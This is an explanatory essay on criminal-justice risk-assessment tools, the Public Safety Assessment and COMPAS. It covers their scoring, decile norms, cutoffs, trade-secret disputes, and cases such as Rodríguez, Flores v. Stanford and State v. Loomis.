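\* One point in total, whether the person has a misdemeanour conviction, a felony conviction or both.

The answers come from the person's adult criminal record, according to the *Public Safety Assessment Risk Factor and Outcome Definitions* (2018), a guide on the Utah courts' website.

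The software then converts the first two totals to scales of 1 to 6:

| Scaled score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure to appear points | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3–4 | 5–6 | 7 |
| New arrest points | 0 | 1–2 | 3–4 | 5–6 | 7–8 | 9–13 |

Suppose police arrest a 21-year-old man for shoplifting. He already has a pending charge and one misdemeanour conviction, and he missed one court date last year. He has no violent convictions and has never been sentenced to jail or prison.

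On the failure-to-appear scale, he gets 1 point for the pending charge, 1 for the conviction and 2 for the missed date, for a total of 4, which converts to a scaled score of 4. On the new-arrest scale, he gets 2 points for his age, 3 for the pending charge, 1 for the conviction and 1 for the missed date, for a total of 7, which converts to a scaled score of 5. On the new-violent-arrest scale, he gets 1 point for the pending charge and 1 for the conviction. The violence flag requires at least 4 points, so he is not flagged.

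Small changes in his record can greatly change the result. Without the pending charge, his new arrest total would fall from 7 to 4 and his scaled score from 5 to 3. A pending charge adds more points to this total than any other single fact, even though he may be innocent of it. If he were 23, his scaled score would be 4. If he had once served a jail sentence, he would have 9 points and the highest possible scaled score. If police had arrested him for a violent offence, he would also have the violence flag.

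People with different point totals can also get the same score. On the scale for new arrests, 9 points and 13 points both become a 6. A judge can still see why each person scored so high, because the PSA's terms of use (Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, 2022) require the report to show the result for every input. The terms also forbid users to combine the three scores into one, and they forbid staff to calculate scores by hand because people make arithmetic mistakes.

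### From a score to a recommendation

The man's scores of 4 and 5 become a recommendation to the judge only through the local decision framework. The officials who write the framework consider state law, how much risk they are willing to tolerate and what they can afford.

A county with plenty of pretrial staff might recommend releasing this man with monthly check-ins, while a neighbouring county with none might recommend cash bail. Although both counties would rate his risk the same, he could go home in one and stay in jail in the other because he couldn't pay.

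Real frameworks attach different recommendations to similar scores. Dane County, Wisconsin, tested the PSA in a randomised trial from 2017 to 2019. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020) reports that the county's framework had four levels of bail: a signature bond, which is a signed promise to return, and cash bail of up to $500, $501 to $2,500, or more than $2,500. In Fresno County, California, the county's website has an illustration by Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research that pairs scores of 5 and 6, close to the worst possible, with release under pretrial services and does not mention money. In Dane County, the framework could recommend more than $2,500 in cash bail for a high-scoring defendant.

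Even within one place, the same score can lead to different recommendations. In New York, a person with 17 points is recommended for release if the charge is a misdemeanour or non-violent felony, but if the charge is a violent felony, the recommendation is "Consider all options".

### COMPAS: questions, scales and a partly published formula

COMPAS uses far more information. In Broward County, Florida, most people answer a questionnaire when they are booked into jail (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016, *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*). It has more than a hundred questions, according to Jabri's paper on predictive power and equity. Some answers come from official records, and others from an interview or the person's own account.

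The software combines the answers into scales and displays the scores as a bar chart. Equivant explains the scales in its *Practitioner's Guide to COMPAS Core* (2019), which is part of the 2020 revision of the Ohio Criminal Sentencing Commission's *Pretrial and Risk Assessment Tool List* (2017). The guide's rule of thumb for beginners is "Big bars, bad – little bars, good." The full assessment has 43 scales, and agencies can choose which to use. Risk scales predict future events, and need scales describe problems that staff might work on, such as drug use, unstable housing, boredom or a habit of making excuses for crime.

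A high score on a need scale may have little to do with the chance of a new arrest. Among about 23,600 people released from California prisons, the substance abuse scale had an AUC of 0.51 for predicting an arrest within two years, barely better than chance, while the general recidivism risk scale had an AUC of 0.70. Equivant does not present the need scales as predictions, but they overlap with the risk scales. Problems with work and education count as a need and also raise a person's score on both of the main risk scales.

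The general recidivism scale also uses arrests, past sentences, drug history, age and age at first arrest. Equivant has a separate bail scale with eight inputs. Several resemble the PSA's, but employment, drug history and length of residence are not in the PSA.

For the violence scale, the company has published the general form of the calculation:

Violence score = − (w₁ × age) − (w₂ × age at first arrest) + (w₃ × history of violence) + (w₄ × vocational and educational problems) + (w₅ × history of noncompliance)

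Noncompliance means breaking the rules of probation, parole or similar supervision. The w's are weights, and the minus signs mean that being older, or having been older when first arrested, lowers the score. Equivant's guide also has a table for converting the result into the final 1 to 10 score. But it does not give the values of the weights, so someone who knew all the answers about a defendant still could not use the formula to check the score.

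An example in the guide shows roughly how much age counts. A 51-year-old man who was first arrested at 33 has earlier arrests for two assaults, domestic violence, a violent property crime and a weapons offence, but no record of noncompliance. His violence score is 3 out of 10. If he were 25 and had first been arrested at 16, it would be 8.

Conversely, a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and a history of failing on supervision can have a medium or high violence score without ever having been arrested for violence. The score leaves out the current offence because equivant generally found that it did not significantly improve the prediction. The company compares this to car insurance, where a young man with bad credit may pay a high premium without ever having had an accident. The comparison explains the statistics well enough, but the consequences of a high premium are only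 financial.

Equivant tells staff to expect to disagree with the computed risk in about 10% of cases. They can then override it and record the reason.

### What a decile means

A COMPAS score is a decile, which ranks a person against a comparison group, or norm group. To create the deciles, Northpointe sorted the group's raw scores from lowest to highest and divided them into ten parts of roughly equal size. The *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012), published by Northpointe, gives the example of a man with a score of 4. About 60% of the group look riskier than he does, 30% look less risky, and the remaining 10% are in the same decile.

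A decile score of 8 therefore does not mean an 80% chance of a new crime, and a person with an 8 is not necessarily twice as risky as a person with a 4. Deciles also cover unequal ranges of the raw score. On the violence scale, deciles 2 to 9 together cover 2.3 units, from −2.9 to −0.6, while decile 10 alone covers 2.5 units, from −0.6 to 1.9. Two people who both have a 10 could have raw scores further apart than those of two people with a 2 and a 9.

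Tied raw scores cause another problem. On the noncompliance scale, 30% of the norm group had a raw score of zero, enough to fill the first three deciles, but the company puts all of them in decile 1.

The score also depends on who is in the comparison group. The standard group has 7,381 people, whom the company selected from assessments made in 2004 and 2005. About 77% were men, and just over half came from probation agencies. An agency can use this mixed group or a narrower one, such as men in jail or women on probation, and some have groups made up of their own cases.

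The choice of comparison group could change a score considerably. In the California prison sample, 69% of people had a new arrest within two years, compared with 17% within one year in a sample of 2,328 people on probation in New York. The gap is very large, even allowing for the different periods. If each agency ranked people only against its own population, a typical person in either place would get about a 5. Equivant's guide warns that a low decile does not necessarily mean low risk if the comparison group is dangerous.

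After Wisconsin's corrections department started using COMPAS, a draft report, *Comparison of CORE Norm Groups*, considered whether the state should replace the mixed national norm group with one that better matched its own prisoners and people under supervision. Such a switch could change someone's decile even if nothing about the person had changed.

### The policy choices

The first choice that data cannot settle is which outcome to predict. Under New York law, judges making release decisions are to focus on whether the defendant will return to court, while judges in Arizona and Iowa are also to consider the danger of new crimes (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*). New York's tool therefore predicts only failure to appear. Definitions of "new arrest" also vary. The PSA's definition includes an arrest by citation or summons,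 in which police don't take the person into custody. The evaluators in Dane County counted a new arrest or citation only if it led to a charge that could bring a jail or prison sentence.

Cutoffs can matter more than the quality of the predictions. New York's 2003 tool had an AUC of 0.670, and its replacement raised this only to 0.677. Yet on the same test cases, the share of people recommended for release rose from 34.8% to 88.4%. Almost all of that increase must have come from where the developers set the cutoff. Judges were already releasing 84% of defendants at some point before their cases ended, far more than the old tool recommended. The Data Collaborative for Justice (2025) found that the new tool still recommended release for 88% of people from 2021 to 2023.

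The developers' aim of keeping missed dates at their existing level was a reasonable preference, but a city that wanted fewer missed dates could keep the same points and raise the cutoffs. The stricter cutoff for violent felonies had little to do with a greater risk of missing court. Among released defendants, 9.7% of those charged with violent felonies missed a date, compared with 13.7% of those charged with misdemeanours, although judges had released a smaller and probably more carefully chosen share of violent felony defendants. The developers projected that a single cutoff for everyone would lead to 41% more missed dates in violent felony cases, and they decided not to accept that increase.

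Someone also has to decide how to word the result. According to Stanford Law School (2019), Kentucky requires risk levels, so it uses a version of the PSA that produces labels such as low, moderate and high. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research avoids the word "risk" when it can and emphasises the chance of success, because most people released before trial come to court and are not arrested again. A judge might well react differently to "75% likely to remain arrest-free" than to "25% likely to be arrested", even though they are the same prediction.

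In COMPAS, "high" on the main risk scales means deciles 8 to 10, so about 30% of the norm group is high risk by definition, however many of them go on to commit crimes. The labels also differ between scales. For example, a score of 5 is "medium" for violence risk but "highly probable" for substance abuse.

People also disagree about which facts a tool may use. Age is one of the best predictors of new offences, and both the PSA and COMPAS use it. The argument against using it is that people cannot control their age, and many see youth as a reason for leniency. New York bars pretrial tools from using age, sex or marital status. The state's marijuana law also led developers to remove relevant marijuana convictions from the Release Assessment, which changed the recommendation in fewer than 1% of cases.

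Leaving out sex makes a tool less accurate. In New York, men and women with high scores attended court at almost the same rate. But among people with 9 to 11 points, the estimated rate was 65% for men and 54% for women, so the single rate on the form overstates how often those women attend. Correcting this would have meant harsher recommendations for some women, and the developers did not change the scores.

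The PSA does not use sex or race either. COMPAS can account for sex through the comparison group, since agencies can choose to rank people only against others of the same sex. A man and a woman with identical raw scores may then get different deciles. In Wisconsin, a defendant named Eric Loomis challenged the use of sex in his assessment.

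## What is kept secret, and does the secrecy serve a purpose?

Loomis also objected that he could not check his score, because Northpointe treats the calculation behind COMPAS as a trade secret. A trade secret is commercially valuable information that the law protects as long as its owner keeps it confidential. Northpointe publishes a good deal about COMPAS but not the weights, so critics who call it a secret algorithm, as they often do, are only partly right.

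### What a vendor can withhold

| | COMPAS | PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Source code (the program that computes the score) | Secret | Matters little, since anyone can redo the sum from the published points |
| Weights | Secret | Public |
| Development data (the past cases behind the weights) | Secret | Not part of the published points |
| Comparison group | Size and make-up public, individual records secret | None, since the scores are not ranks |
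| Cutoffs | Public | Public |
| Validation results | Some public | Public for many places |
| One person's recorded answers | In the agency's hands | On the report to the judge |

Developers can publish a tool's weights without publishing the data behind them. With the PSA's table of points, a defence lawyer can recompute a client's score in a few minutes. But she can't work out from the table whether a pending charge deserves three points or two, because that depends on the cases the developers used. A researcher can test a tool without knowing its weights, using only a list of scores and a record of what people did next, as the non-profit newsroom ProPublica did with COMPAS in Broward County.

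Northpointe gave ProPublica the basics of its formula in 2016. According to ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, the company withheld the specific calculations as proprietary. Its guide for practitioners lists the questions that feed each scale, but not how the answers combine.

The test results are incomplete. Northpointe published a validation study in 2009, but EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, points out that the study did not assess accuracy by ethnicity. The company also tests its own products. Its researchers ran the validation study for a new pretrial tool it built for California, as Stanford Law School's *COMPAS PRRS II Factsheet* (2019) records. Outsiders sometimes run the tests. *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center*, a 2026 university study of a New Mexico jail, is publicly available online.

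### Where the secrecy comes from

American law defines a trade secret broadly. *The Need for Transparency in the Age of Predictive Sentencing Algorithms* (Carlson, 2017) quotes a standard definition that covers any formula or compilation of information that gives a business an advantage over competitors who don't know it. The weights in COMPAS fit that definition if they give Northpointe such an advantage.

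Michaels (2023), in *Elevating Corporate Profits over Individual Liberty*, explains that the owner of a trade secret can sue only people who had a duty to keep it secret or who got it by improper means. Trade secret law does not give the owner a right to keep information from a court. A judge asked to order disclosure weighs the requesting party's need for the information against the harm that releasing it might do.

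Contracts matter because a vendor that wants to keep a secret has to bind its customers to keep it too. *Innovating Criminal Justice* (Ram, 2018) describes an extreme example from policing, in which Harris Corporation, which makes devices that track mobile phones, secured the federal government's help in hiding the devices' existence from defence lawyers and even judges. Northpointe has never hidden the existence of its tools in this way.

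Public records laws give the public only limited access to vendors' formulas. Under the federal Freedom of Information Act of 1966, anyone can ask a federal agency for its records, and states have similar laws. But a request covers only records that the agency possesses or controls, so it will not produce weights that the vendor never handed over. The federal law also has nine exemptions, including one for trade secrets and confidential commercial information. Carlson notes that the Supreme Court held in 1979 that these exemptions allow agencies to withhold records but do not require them to. An agency could therefore release a formula unless a contract or another law prevented it.

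### Glenn Rodríguez's parole

The best-known example of harm comes from New York, where a prisoner named Glenn Rodríguez was denied parole and then noticed a mistake in the answers on his COMPAS form. *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020) reports that he could not get the decision changed because he could not show that the mistake had affected his score. He needed to know how much the answer counted, and Northpointe considers the weights a trade secret.

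If a clerk had wrongly recorded a pending charge for the 21-year-old shoplifting suspect in the previous section, his lawyer could use the PSA's published table to show that his new arrest score should be 3 instead of 5. Rodríguez could see his inputs, which some people can't, but he couldn't show what his score should have been.

The board might not have released him even with a correct score, since it considers other things as well. But by 2021, New York's rules required the board to consider the COMPAS score, and to give an individual reason if a decision to refuse parole departed from it.

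Secrecy was only part of the problem. Staff could have entered the correct answer, rerun the software and told Rodríguez the new score without revealing any of the formula's weights. Northpointe might object to unlimited reruns, because someone who changed one answer at a time could eventually work out the formula, but a single rerun to correct a documented mistake would reveal very little about it.

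### Trade secrets in criminal cases

The legal scholar Rebecca Wexler used the Rodríguez case in *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* (2018) to argue that courts give companies too much protection when a defendant's freedom is at stake. By her account, developers refuse to comply even with subpoenas that would keep the information under seal, and judges in criminal cases often let them. She finds that those judges tend to assume anything a defendant's expert sees will eventually reach the company's rivals.

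Ram gives an example involving DNA software, which is not a risk assessment tool but raises the same issue. Billy Ray Johnson received a life sentence in California in 2015 after a program called TrueAllele linked him to several crime scenes. His lawyer offered to sign a protective order, a court order that would have limited who could see the program's source code and what they could do with it. The program's creator still refused to show the code, and the judge admitted the results.

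According to Michaels, judges usually let a company that sues over a software patent inspect its opponent's source code, even when the two are direct competitors. The owner may put the code on a standalone computer and watch while the other side's expert reads it. In one case, the court ordered that anyone who broke the protective order would have to drop their claims. Michaels argues that the case for disclosure should be stronger in criminal courts, because the defendant could lose his liberty and could not launch a rival product.

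That comparison seems right. Michaels also suggests that a leak would do little damage because AI tools are hard to recreate, but this argument does not fit COMPAS. A random forest with thousands of branches might be hard to recreate, but the COMPAS violence formula has only five terms, and a competitor who obtained the weights could easily copy it. Northpointe therefore has more reason to worry about a leak than Michaels allows.

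### Does innovation need secrecy?

Companies defend trade secrecy partly by arguing that nobody would pay to develop a tool if rivals could copy it for free. Ram replies that secrecy is only one way to reward developers. A government can also offer grants before the work starts, prizes for good results, tax breaks, or exclusive rights for a limited time. In most of these cases, it can require the developer to publish the tool.

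Ram's argument is especially strong in criminal justice because the government is the main customer, and often the only one. It already funds the research through the price it pays for the tools, so it could fund the research another way. She therefore thinks judges can order disclosure without fearing that useful tools will vanish. If developers needed more money, other parts of government could provide it.

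The history of these tools mostly supports her. Federal parole researchers built the Salient Factor Score, a foundation paid for the PSA, and New York City's pretrial agency published almost every step in the making of its tool. None of these tools depended on secret weights, but each needed someone willing to pay for it, and COMPAS offers many needs scales that short pretrial tools lack. Rudin and colleagues accept that protecting a company's years of work on such a product can seem reasonable, but they argue that it is unnecessary here because academics have always been willing to build prediction models for courts for free.

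### Private control of public decisions

Carlson's objection concerns democracy more than any single defendant. She argues that a company that profits from doing the government's work should meet the government's standards of openness. She proposes amending the Freedom of Information Act and its state equivalents so that the trade secret exemption no longer covers risk assessment tools used in sentencing.

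One of her examples is Paul Zilly, who was convicted in Wisconsin of stealing a lawnmower and some tools. Prosecutors had agreed to recommend a year in the county jail. The judge looked at Zilly's COMPAS scores, rejected the deal and gave him two years in prison. At an appeals hearing, the judge said that without COMPAS he would probably have given Zilly a year and a half. By that account, the scores added about six months to the sentence, and the public could not find out how the private company's product had calculated them.

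Carlson draws on *The Scored Society* (2014), in which law professors Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale discuss scoring systems of all kinds. They argue that programmers' values and biases end up in the scores, despite supporters' frequent claim that scoring removes human bias by treating everyone alike. Legal scholar Jessica Eaglin makes this point about tools that predict reoffending. Their developers have to make choices about accuracy, equality and the purpose of punishment, with little law to guide them and with interests that differ from the public's.

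Publishing a tool's scoring rules does not fully give the public control over them. A private foundation paid for the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), and no legislature voted on how many points a pending charge should add. But because the points are public, a legislator who thinks three is too many can object.

### The replies

Angel Ilarraza, a director at Northpointe, told the ABA Journal, "There's no secret sauce to what we do; it's just not clearly understood." The company also complains that critics exaggerate the tool's complexity. The *Official Response to Science Advances*, equivant's reply to a 2018 study by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid, says that COMPAS risk assessment uses six inputs and that most of the 137 questionnaire items concern needs. The correction is fair, but an input can itself be a scale built from several questions. By Rudin and colleagues' count, the violence score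 uses up to 26 of the items.

Defenders of the tools also reply that the people who matter can already see enough. *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020) quotes two Northpointe researchers, Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza, as saying that every agency using the tools has "full access" to the variables, logic and scoring processes. Rudin and colleagues respond that the agency is not the person being scored. Defenders add that this person can check his own answers for mistakes, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted a version of that argument in *State v. Loomis*. The Rodríguez case is the obvious problem with this argument.

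An agency can check a tool's predictions against later arrests without seeing the formula, and Jeffrey Harmon, Northpointe's general manager, argued that outcomes are all anyone needs to validate a tool. But a tool that predicts well on average can still be badly wrong about someone whose form contains an error. Agencies also often skip that check against outcomes. Carlson cites a 2001 survey in which only 30% of the agencies using these tools had validated them on their own population.

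Officials have mostly defended the tools' usefulness rather than their secrecy. Christine Remington, an assistant attorney general in Wisconsin, argued that relying on evidence has worked better than relying on intuition alone in assessing risks and needs. The federal government advised the Supreme Court not to hear Loomis's appeal, arguing that Wisconsin had not violated his rights. But it conceded that some uses of an undisclosed algorithm could raise constitutional problems.

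A more difficult objection for the critics is that nobody can inspect a judge's reasoning either. Rudin and colleagues agree, and say that a court that dropped COMPAS without adopting an open tool would still rely on reasoning that nobody can inspect. They add that secret weights make a judge's job harder. A judge who learns that a defendant has just finished drug treatment may want to adjust the score, but can't sensibly do so without knowing how much age and criminal record contributed to it.

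Finally, Northpointe says that rivals would copy its product if it disclosed the formula. That could be true even if the formula contains nothing special, because simple formulas are the easiest to copy, but it is unclear whether this one would be worth copying.

### Rebuilding COMPAS from outside

Rudin and colleagues tried to work out the COMPAS formula from public records. They started with ProPublica's data on people in Broward County, which include raw scores, and added probation records from the county clerk. They could reconstruct all four items on criminal involvement, eight of the nine on violence and three of the five on noncompliance. They had none of the 12 items on work and education and none of the 10 on substance abuse.

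They began with age because the published formula makes a clear prediction about it. People whose current arrest is their first, and who have no other risk factors, should have the lowest possible score for their age. If the formula multiplies age by a fixed weight, as Northpointe's guide indicates, those lowest scores should form a straight line, dropping by the same amount with each year of age.

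They fell along a curve instead. These are the estimates for the violence score:

| Age | Change in raw score for each extra year |
|---|---|
| Up to about 22 | −0.205 |
| About 22 to 35 | −0.070 |
| About 35 to 48 | −0.040 |
| Over about 48 | −0.026 |

An extra year lowers the score about eight times as much at age 20 as at age 50. This estimate is based on only 92 people, and it assumes that at most ages someone in the data had the lowest possible score on the items that only the company could see.

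Northpointe's response largely settled the matter. Jackson and Mendoza said that the guide's formula was an informal description for practitioners, and that transformations of the variables were beyond its scope. Rudin and colleagues took this as a sign that they had been right about age. They wrote, "Is this truly an informal description? It is an equation!" A defence lawyer who relied on the guide would also have mistaken the formula for the exact one.

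Their findings about criminal history are much less certain. After they subtracted the effect of age, the criminal history items explained surprisingly little of what remained, and they concluded that COMPAS depends only weakly on criminal history. Northpointe pointed out that they had counted charges, while the tool counts arrests. When they switched to arrests, they found a somewhat clearer pattern, and they acknowledged that cleaner data might reveal more.

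Outsiders who have to guess at a formula can also see faults it does not have. ProPublica sorted people into three broad age groups when it tested whether race affected the scores. Rudin and colleagues argue that this crude treatment of age could have made race look more important than it was. The wider dispute about COMPAS and race does not depend on this test, but the company's secrecy left critics to guess at facts that would have helped to settle that dispute.

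The data also contained scores that looked like mistakes. One man with 22 earlier arrests and 40 charges, including armed robbery, received the lowest possible violence score. Someone may have typed in the wrong record, or COMPAS may have worked as designed. Only someone with access to the inputs and the formula could tell which had happened.

If staff got 1% of answers wrong and errors were independent, about three-quarters of 137-item questionnaires would contain at least one error, and about 40% would contain two or more. Rudin and colleagues overstate the problem when they suggest that almost every questionnaire would contain several errors at that rate. The chance of at least one error among the 26 items that can affect the violence score would be about 23%. That is still a lot of people, though many of the errors would be too small to change a person's decile.

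Typing errors also affect open tools. In California, someone entered far too low a figure for a man's criminal history into a simple scoring system. A court released him, and according to Rudin and colleagues, he then murdered a bystander. When the points are published, anyone who checks a score can find such an error more easily.

Their most important claim is that simple, open models predict reoffending as well as COMPAS does. One model from this line of research predicts a new arrest for men aged 19 or 20, for people aged 21 or 22 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. They do not recommend using that rule, but they argue that if it can match COMPAS, courts have no reason to buy a secret formula. When Dressel and Farid reported a similar result, Equivant said it confirmed that COMPAS predicts well. Both views can be true, because COMPAS may be a respectable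 tool even if its weights would be of little value to a competitor.

Rudin is not a neutral party. She builds open models, and Arnold Ventures, which funds the PSA, paid for part of the study. But she and her colleagues published their code, so anyone can rerun their analysis, which is not possible with Northpointe's.

### What a protective order can do

In 2021 a federal court had to decide whether Rudin could see the real formula. Several New York prisoners serving life sentences for crimes they had committed as children had sued the parole board, arguing that COMPAS counted their youth against them. One of them, L'Mani Delima, had been convicted at 13. He was now 26, had a high violence score and had been denied parole three times.

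In February 2021 the court ordered Northpointe to hand over its regression models for two risk scales and the data on its comparison group. Only eight named lawyers could see the material, and they could not show it to their clients. Northpointe then refused to let the prisoners' expert, Rudin, see it. The company said giving her access would threaten its "very existence", and pointed out that she had publicly called for it to go out of business.

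In *Flores v. Stanford* (2021), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York ruled against Northpointe. Rudin had never worked for a competitor, and she had promised under oath to keep the material confidential. The judge found her public comments troubling but saw no evidence that she would break that promise. A leak would cause Northpointe a financial loss that damages could repay, but the lawyers could not understand the models without Rudin. The judge added restrictions and warned her not to give even the impression of using the material elsewhere.

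The ruling is good evidence that a court can protect a vendor and still let an expert examine its formula. It did not establish that the weights are a trade secret, because the prisoners' lawyers had accepted that they were until it was too late to argue otherwise. It also has not led to a public answer about how COMPAS treats youth. The parties were in mediation in May 2023, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Flores v. Stanford*, which lists the case as ongoing.

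A protective order suits source code best, since an expert can look for bugs on a secure computer and nobody else needs to read the code. Development and comparison-group data contain information about thousands of people, so privacy is a good reason to limit access to them, whoever owns the tool. For most purposes, a published summary of who is in the data would be enough.

Keeping a person's own assessment answers secret does the most harm. It is also the hardest secrecy to justify, because a competitor learns nothing useful from one person's arrest record. The Computing Community Consortium's *National Institute of Justice RFI Response* (2024) argues that a detained person and his lawyer need to know what data a system used about him, where it came from and how it led to the recommendation. Validation results and cutoffs should also be public, because an agency can't judge the tool it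 is buying without them, and publishing them would not let anyone copy it.

It is hard to decide whether weights should be secret, because they have some commercial value but are also what Rodríguez needed. Another possible reason to hide them is that COMPAS relies partly on interviews, and people who knew which answers raised their scores could lie. That reason does not apply to age or criminal record, which officials can check. *Input Regarding AI and Criminal Justice* (2024), from the Wilson Center for Science and Justice at Duke University, proposes a strong presumption in favour of fully interpretable tools whenever liberty is at stake. A vendor could still try to justify a secret formula, but it would have to meet a high burden, which would be difficult given the evidence that simple open models perform as well.

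Relying on protective orders instead would leave most prisoners without help. The New York plaintiffs had private lawyers and a leading expert, and it still took them almost three years after suing to get the order for the models. A prisoner preparing for a parole hearing seldom has such support. The lawyers and experts in *Flores* may use what they learned for that case only, so the next person who finds a mistake on his form will have to start again.

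## Can a defendant see and challenge the score?

A defendant has a constitutional right to a sentence based on accurate information. The right comes from due process, which forbids a state to take away someone's liberty without a fair procedure. The US Supreme Court recognized it in *Townsend v. Burke* (1948). A defendant must also have a chance to respond to what the judge has read. In *Gardner v. Florida* (1977), the Supreme Court's lead opinion found that a judge violated due process by imposing a death sentence after reading part of a presentence report that the lawyers never saw. A Wisconsin appeals court applied the same reasoning to lesser penalties in 1989, on the grounds that the defendant is best placed to correct a report about his own life.

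These rights are weaker than the ones a defendant has at trial. The rules of evidence mostly do not apply at sentencing, so a defence lawyer usually can't keep a score out by arguing that it would fail the trial test for scientific evidence. The older cases also left open whether a defendant must be shown only the score, the answers behind it too, or the weights as well.

### Eric Loomis's sentence

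The leading case on whether defendants can see and challenge their scores is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors in La Crosse County said Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting, and charged him with five offences. Loomis said he had driven the car only after the shooting. He pleaded guilty to two of the less serious charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without the owner's consent. Prosecutors dropped the other charges but had them "read in", so the judge could still consider them at sentencing.

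The presentence report included a COMPAS bar chart, on which Loomis scored high for pretrial, general and violent reoffending. It also included a warning that risk scores were not intended to determine the severity of a sentence or whether someone goes to prison. The prosecutor still cited the scores as a factor in the sentence. Judge Scott Horne told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community". He ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history, his record on supervision and the risk assessment. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five years of supervision, out of a possible 17 and a half years.

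Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. His expert, David Thompson, testified that a judge looking at the chart doesn't know how COMPAS compares a defendant with other people, or even whether those people live in Wisconsin, New York or California. Judge Horne refused the request and said he would have imposed the same sentence without the scores.

### The three arguments

On appeal, Rosenberg's *Brief of Defendant-Appellant* (2015) argued that the judge had violated Loomis's right to due process by considering the assessment at all. The state's lawyers, Schimel and Remington (2016), replied that the judge had used his discretion properly. All seven justices sided with the state, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016).

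Loomis compared his position to Gardner's. He could not check the accuracy of his scores because Northpointe would not disclose how it weighed the factors. The justices answered that he and the judge had seen the same report. It listed 21 questions and answers about his past, including 12 earlier arrests and four new charges or arrests while on probation. They said he could have corrected any mistakes in it, or argued that other facts about him showed the scores were wrong.

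The justices admitted that the evidence on COMPAS was mixed and said they were in no position to judge the science. A 2007 study for California's prison system found no sound evidence that the tool predicted reoffending there. A 2010 study for the same agency found that the general recidivism scale met the usual standard for accuracy but the violence scale did not. Wisconsin had not completed its own study.

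Loomis also argued that a score based on group data cannot support an individual sentence. The court partly agreed, and said a sentence resting mainly on COMPAS could violate due process. But it thought a score considered alongside other evidence gave the judge a fuller picture of the defendant. Loomis's objection is weaker than it sounds, because a judge who expects a man with 12 arrests to be arrested again is also reasoning from what other people have done.

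Secrecy made the dispute over how COMPAS used sex the hardest to settle. Loomis said that COMPAS treated being male as a risk factor. The state said that the corrections department used the same assessment for everyone and then ranked each person against others of the same sex. Nobody in the courtroom could show who was right. Counting maleness as a risk factor would raise Loomis's score, while ranking him only against other men would probably lower it, because men reoffend more on average and so make a riskier comparison group.

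The court upheld the use of sex without settling which method COMPAS used. It reasoned that a tool that ignored sex would misclassify both men and women. That is a good reason to use sex as an input but a weak one for ranking men and women separately. A woman who scores 8 when ranked against other women is probably a lower risk than a man who scores 8 when ranked against other men, but the judge sees identical bars for both.

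Loomis cited *Craig v. Boren* (1976), in which the US Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that let women buy weak beer at 18 but made men wait until 21. The Court held that the state's statistics about young men's drinking did not justify the law. But that case concerned equal protection, which limits when a state may treat groups differently, and Loomis had made only a due process claim. He therefore had to prove that Horne had relied on his sex in choosing the sentence, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court found that he had not proved it.

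### What judges may do with COMPAS

Wisconsin judges may use risk scores to help identify low-risk people who can avoid prison, to assess whether someone can be supervised safely in the community, and to set the terms of probation. They may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe a sentence should be. The scores also may not be the deciding factor in whether community supervision would be safe. A judge who considers them must give other reasons that independently support the sentence.

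These rules are hard to reconcile, because deciding that a low-risk person can avoid prison is a decision about whether to imprison someone. If a low score helps one defendant stay out of prison, a defendant with a high score does not get that help, even if the judge never counts the score against him.

The court also ordered written warnings. Any presentence report that includes a COMPAS risk assessment must now list the limits on its use and tell the judge that:

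- Northpointe has invoked trade secrecy to avoid disclosing how it weighs factors or calculates scores
- the scores can identify groups of high-risk offenders, but not a particular high-risk individual
- some studies have raised questions about whether COMPAS disproportionately classifies minority offenders as higher risk
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has completed a validation study for Wisconsin, and risk tools need constant monitoring as populations change
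- Northpointe developed COMPAS for corrections officials' decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, and not for sentencing

The court allowed this list of warnings to change as new research appeared. Horne had not seen the warnings when he sentenced Loomis, but the justices let the sentence stand because he had given the scores little or no weight.

Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote separately to say that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it. She quoted a dictionary, where the difference between the two words is clear, but it is harder to see in court because a judge who gives a score any weight is relying on it at least a little.

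In a separate opinion, Justice Shirley Abrahamson joined the majority but would have required judges to discuss a tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance on the record. She disclosed that the justices had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how COMPAS works and had got few answers. She wrote that "the court needed all the help it could get," but her colleagues had refused, without explanation, Northpointe's offer of a brief on the tool's history and accuracy.

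In 2017 the US Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's appeal. That left the Wisconsin ruling in place but did not endorse it, and courts in other states remain free to disagree.

### Is it enough to check the answers?

*Algorithmic Injustice* (Freeman, 2016) argues that the Wisconsin court failed to protect defendants' due process rights. The weakest part of the ruling is its claim that a defendant can test a score by checking his answers. He can spot a wrong number of arrests that way, but he can't tell whether the error changed his score, which is what Glenn Rodríguez needed to show New York's parole board. In addition, the 21 questions covered Loomis's criminal history, while COMPAS risk scores also draw on matters such as work and education.

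A defendant's score can mislead the judge even when all his answers are correct, because the weights may be poor or the comparison group may not suit him. A local validation study could make up for much of the secrecy by showing how often people with his score went on to reoffend. Loomis had neither the weights nor a Wisconsin study, so he could only argue that he was less dangerous than the chart suggested. Any defendant can make that argument without learning anything about the chart.

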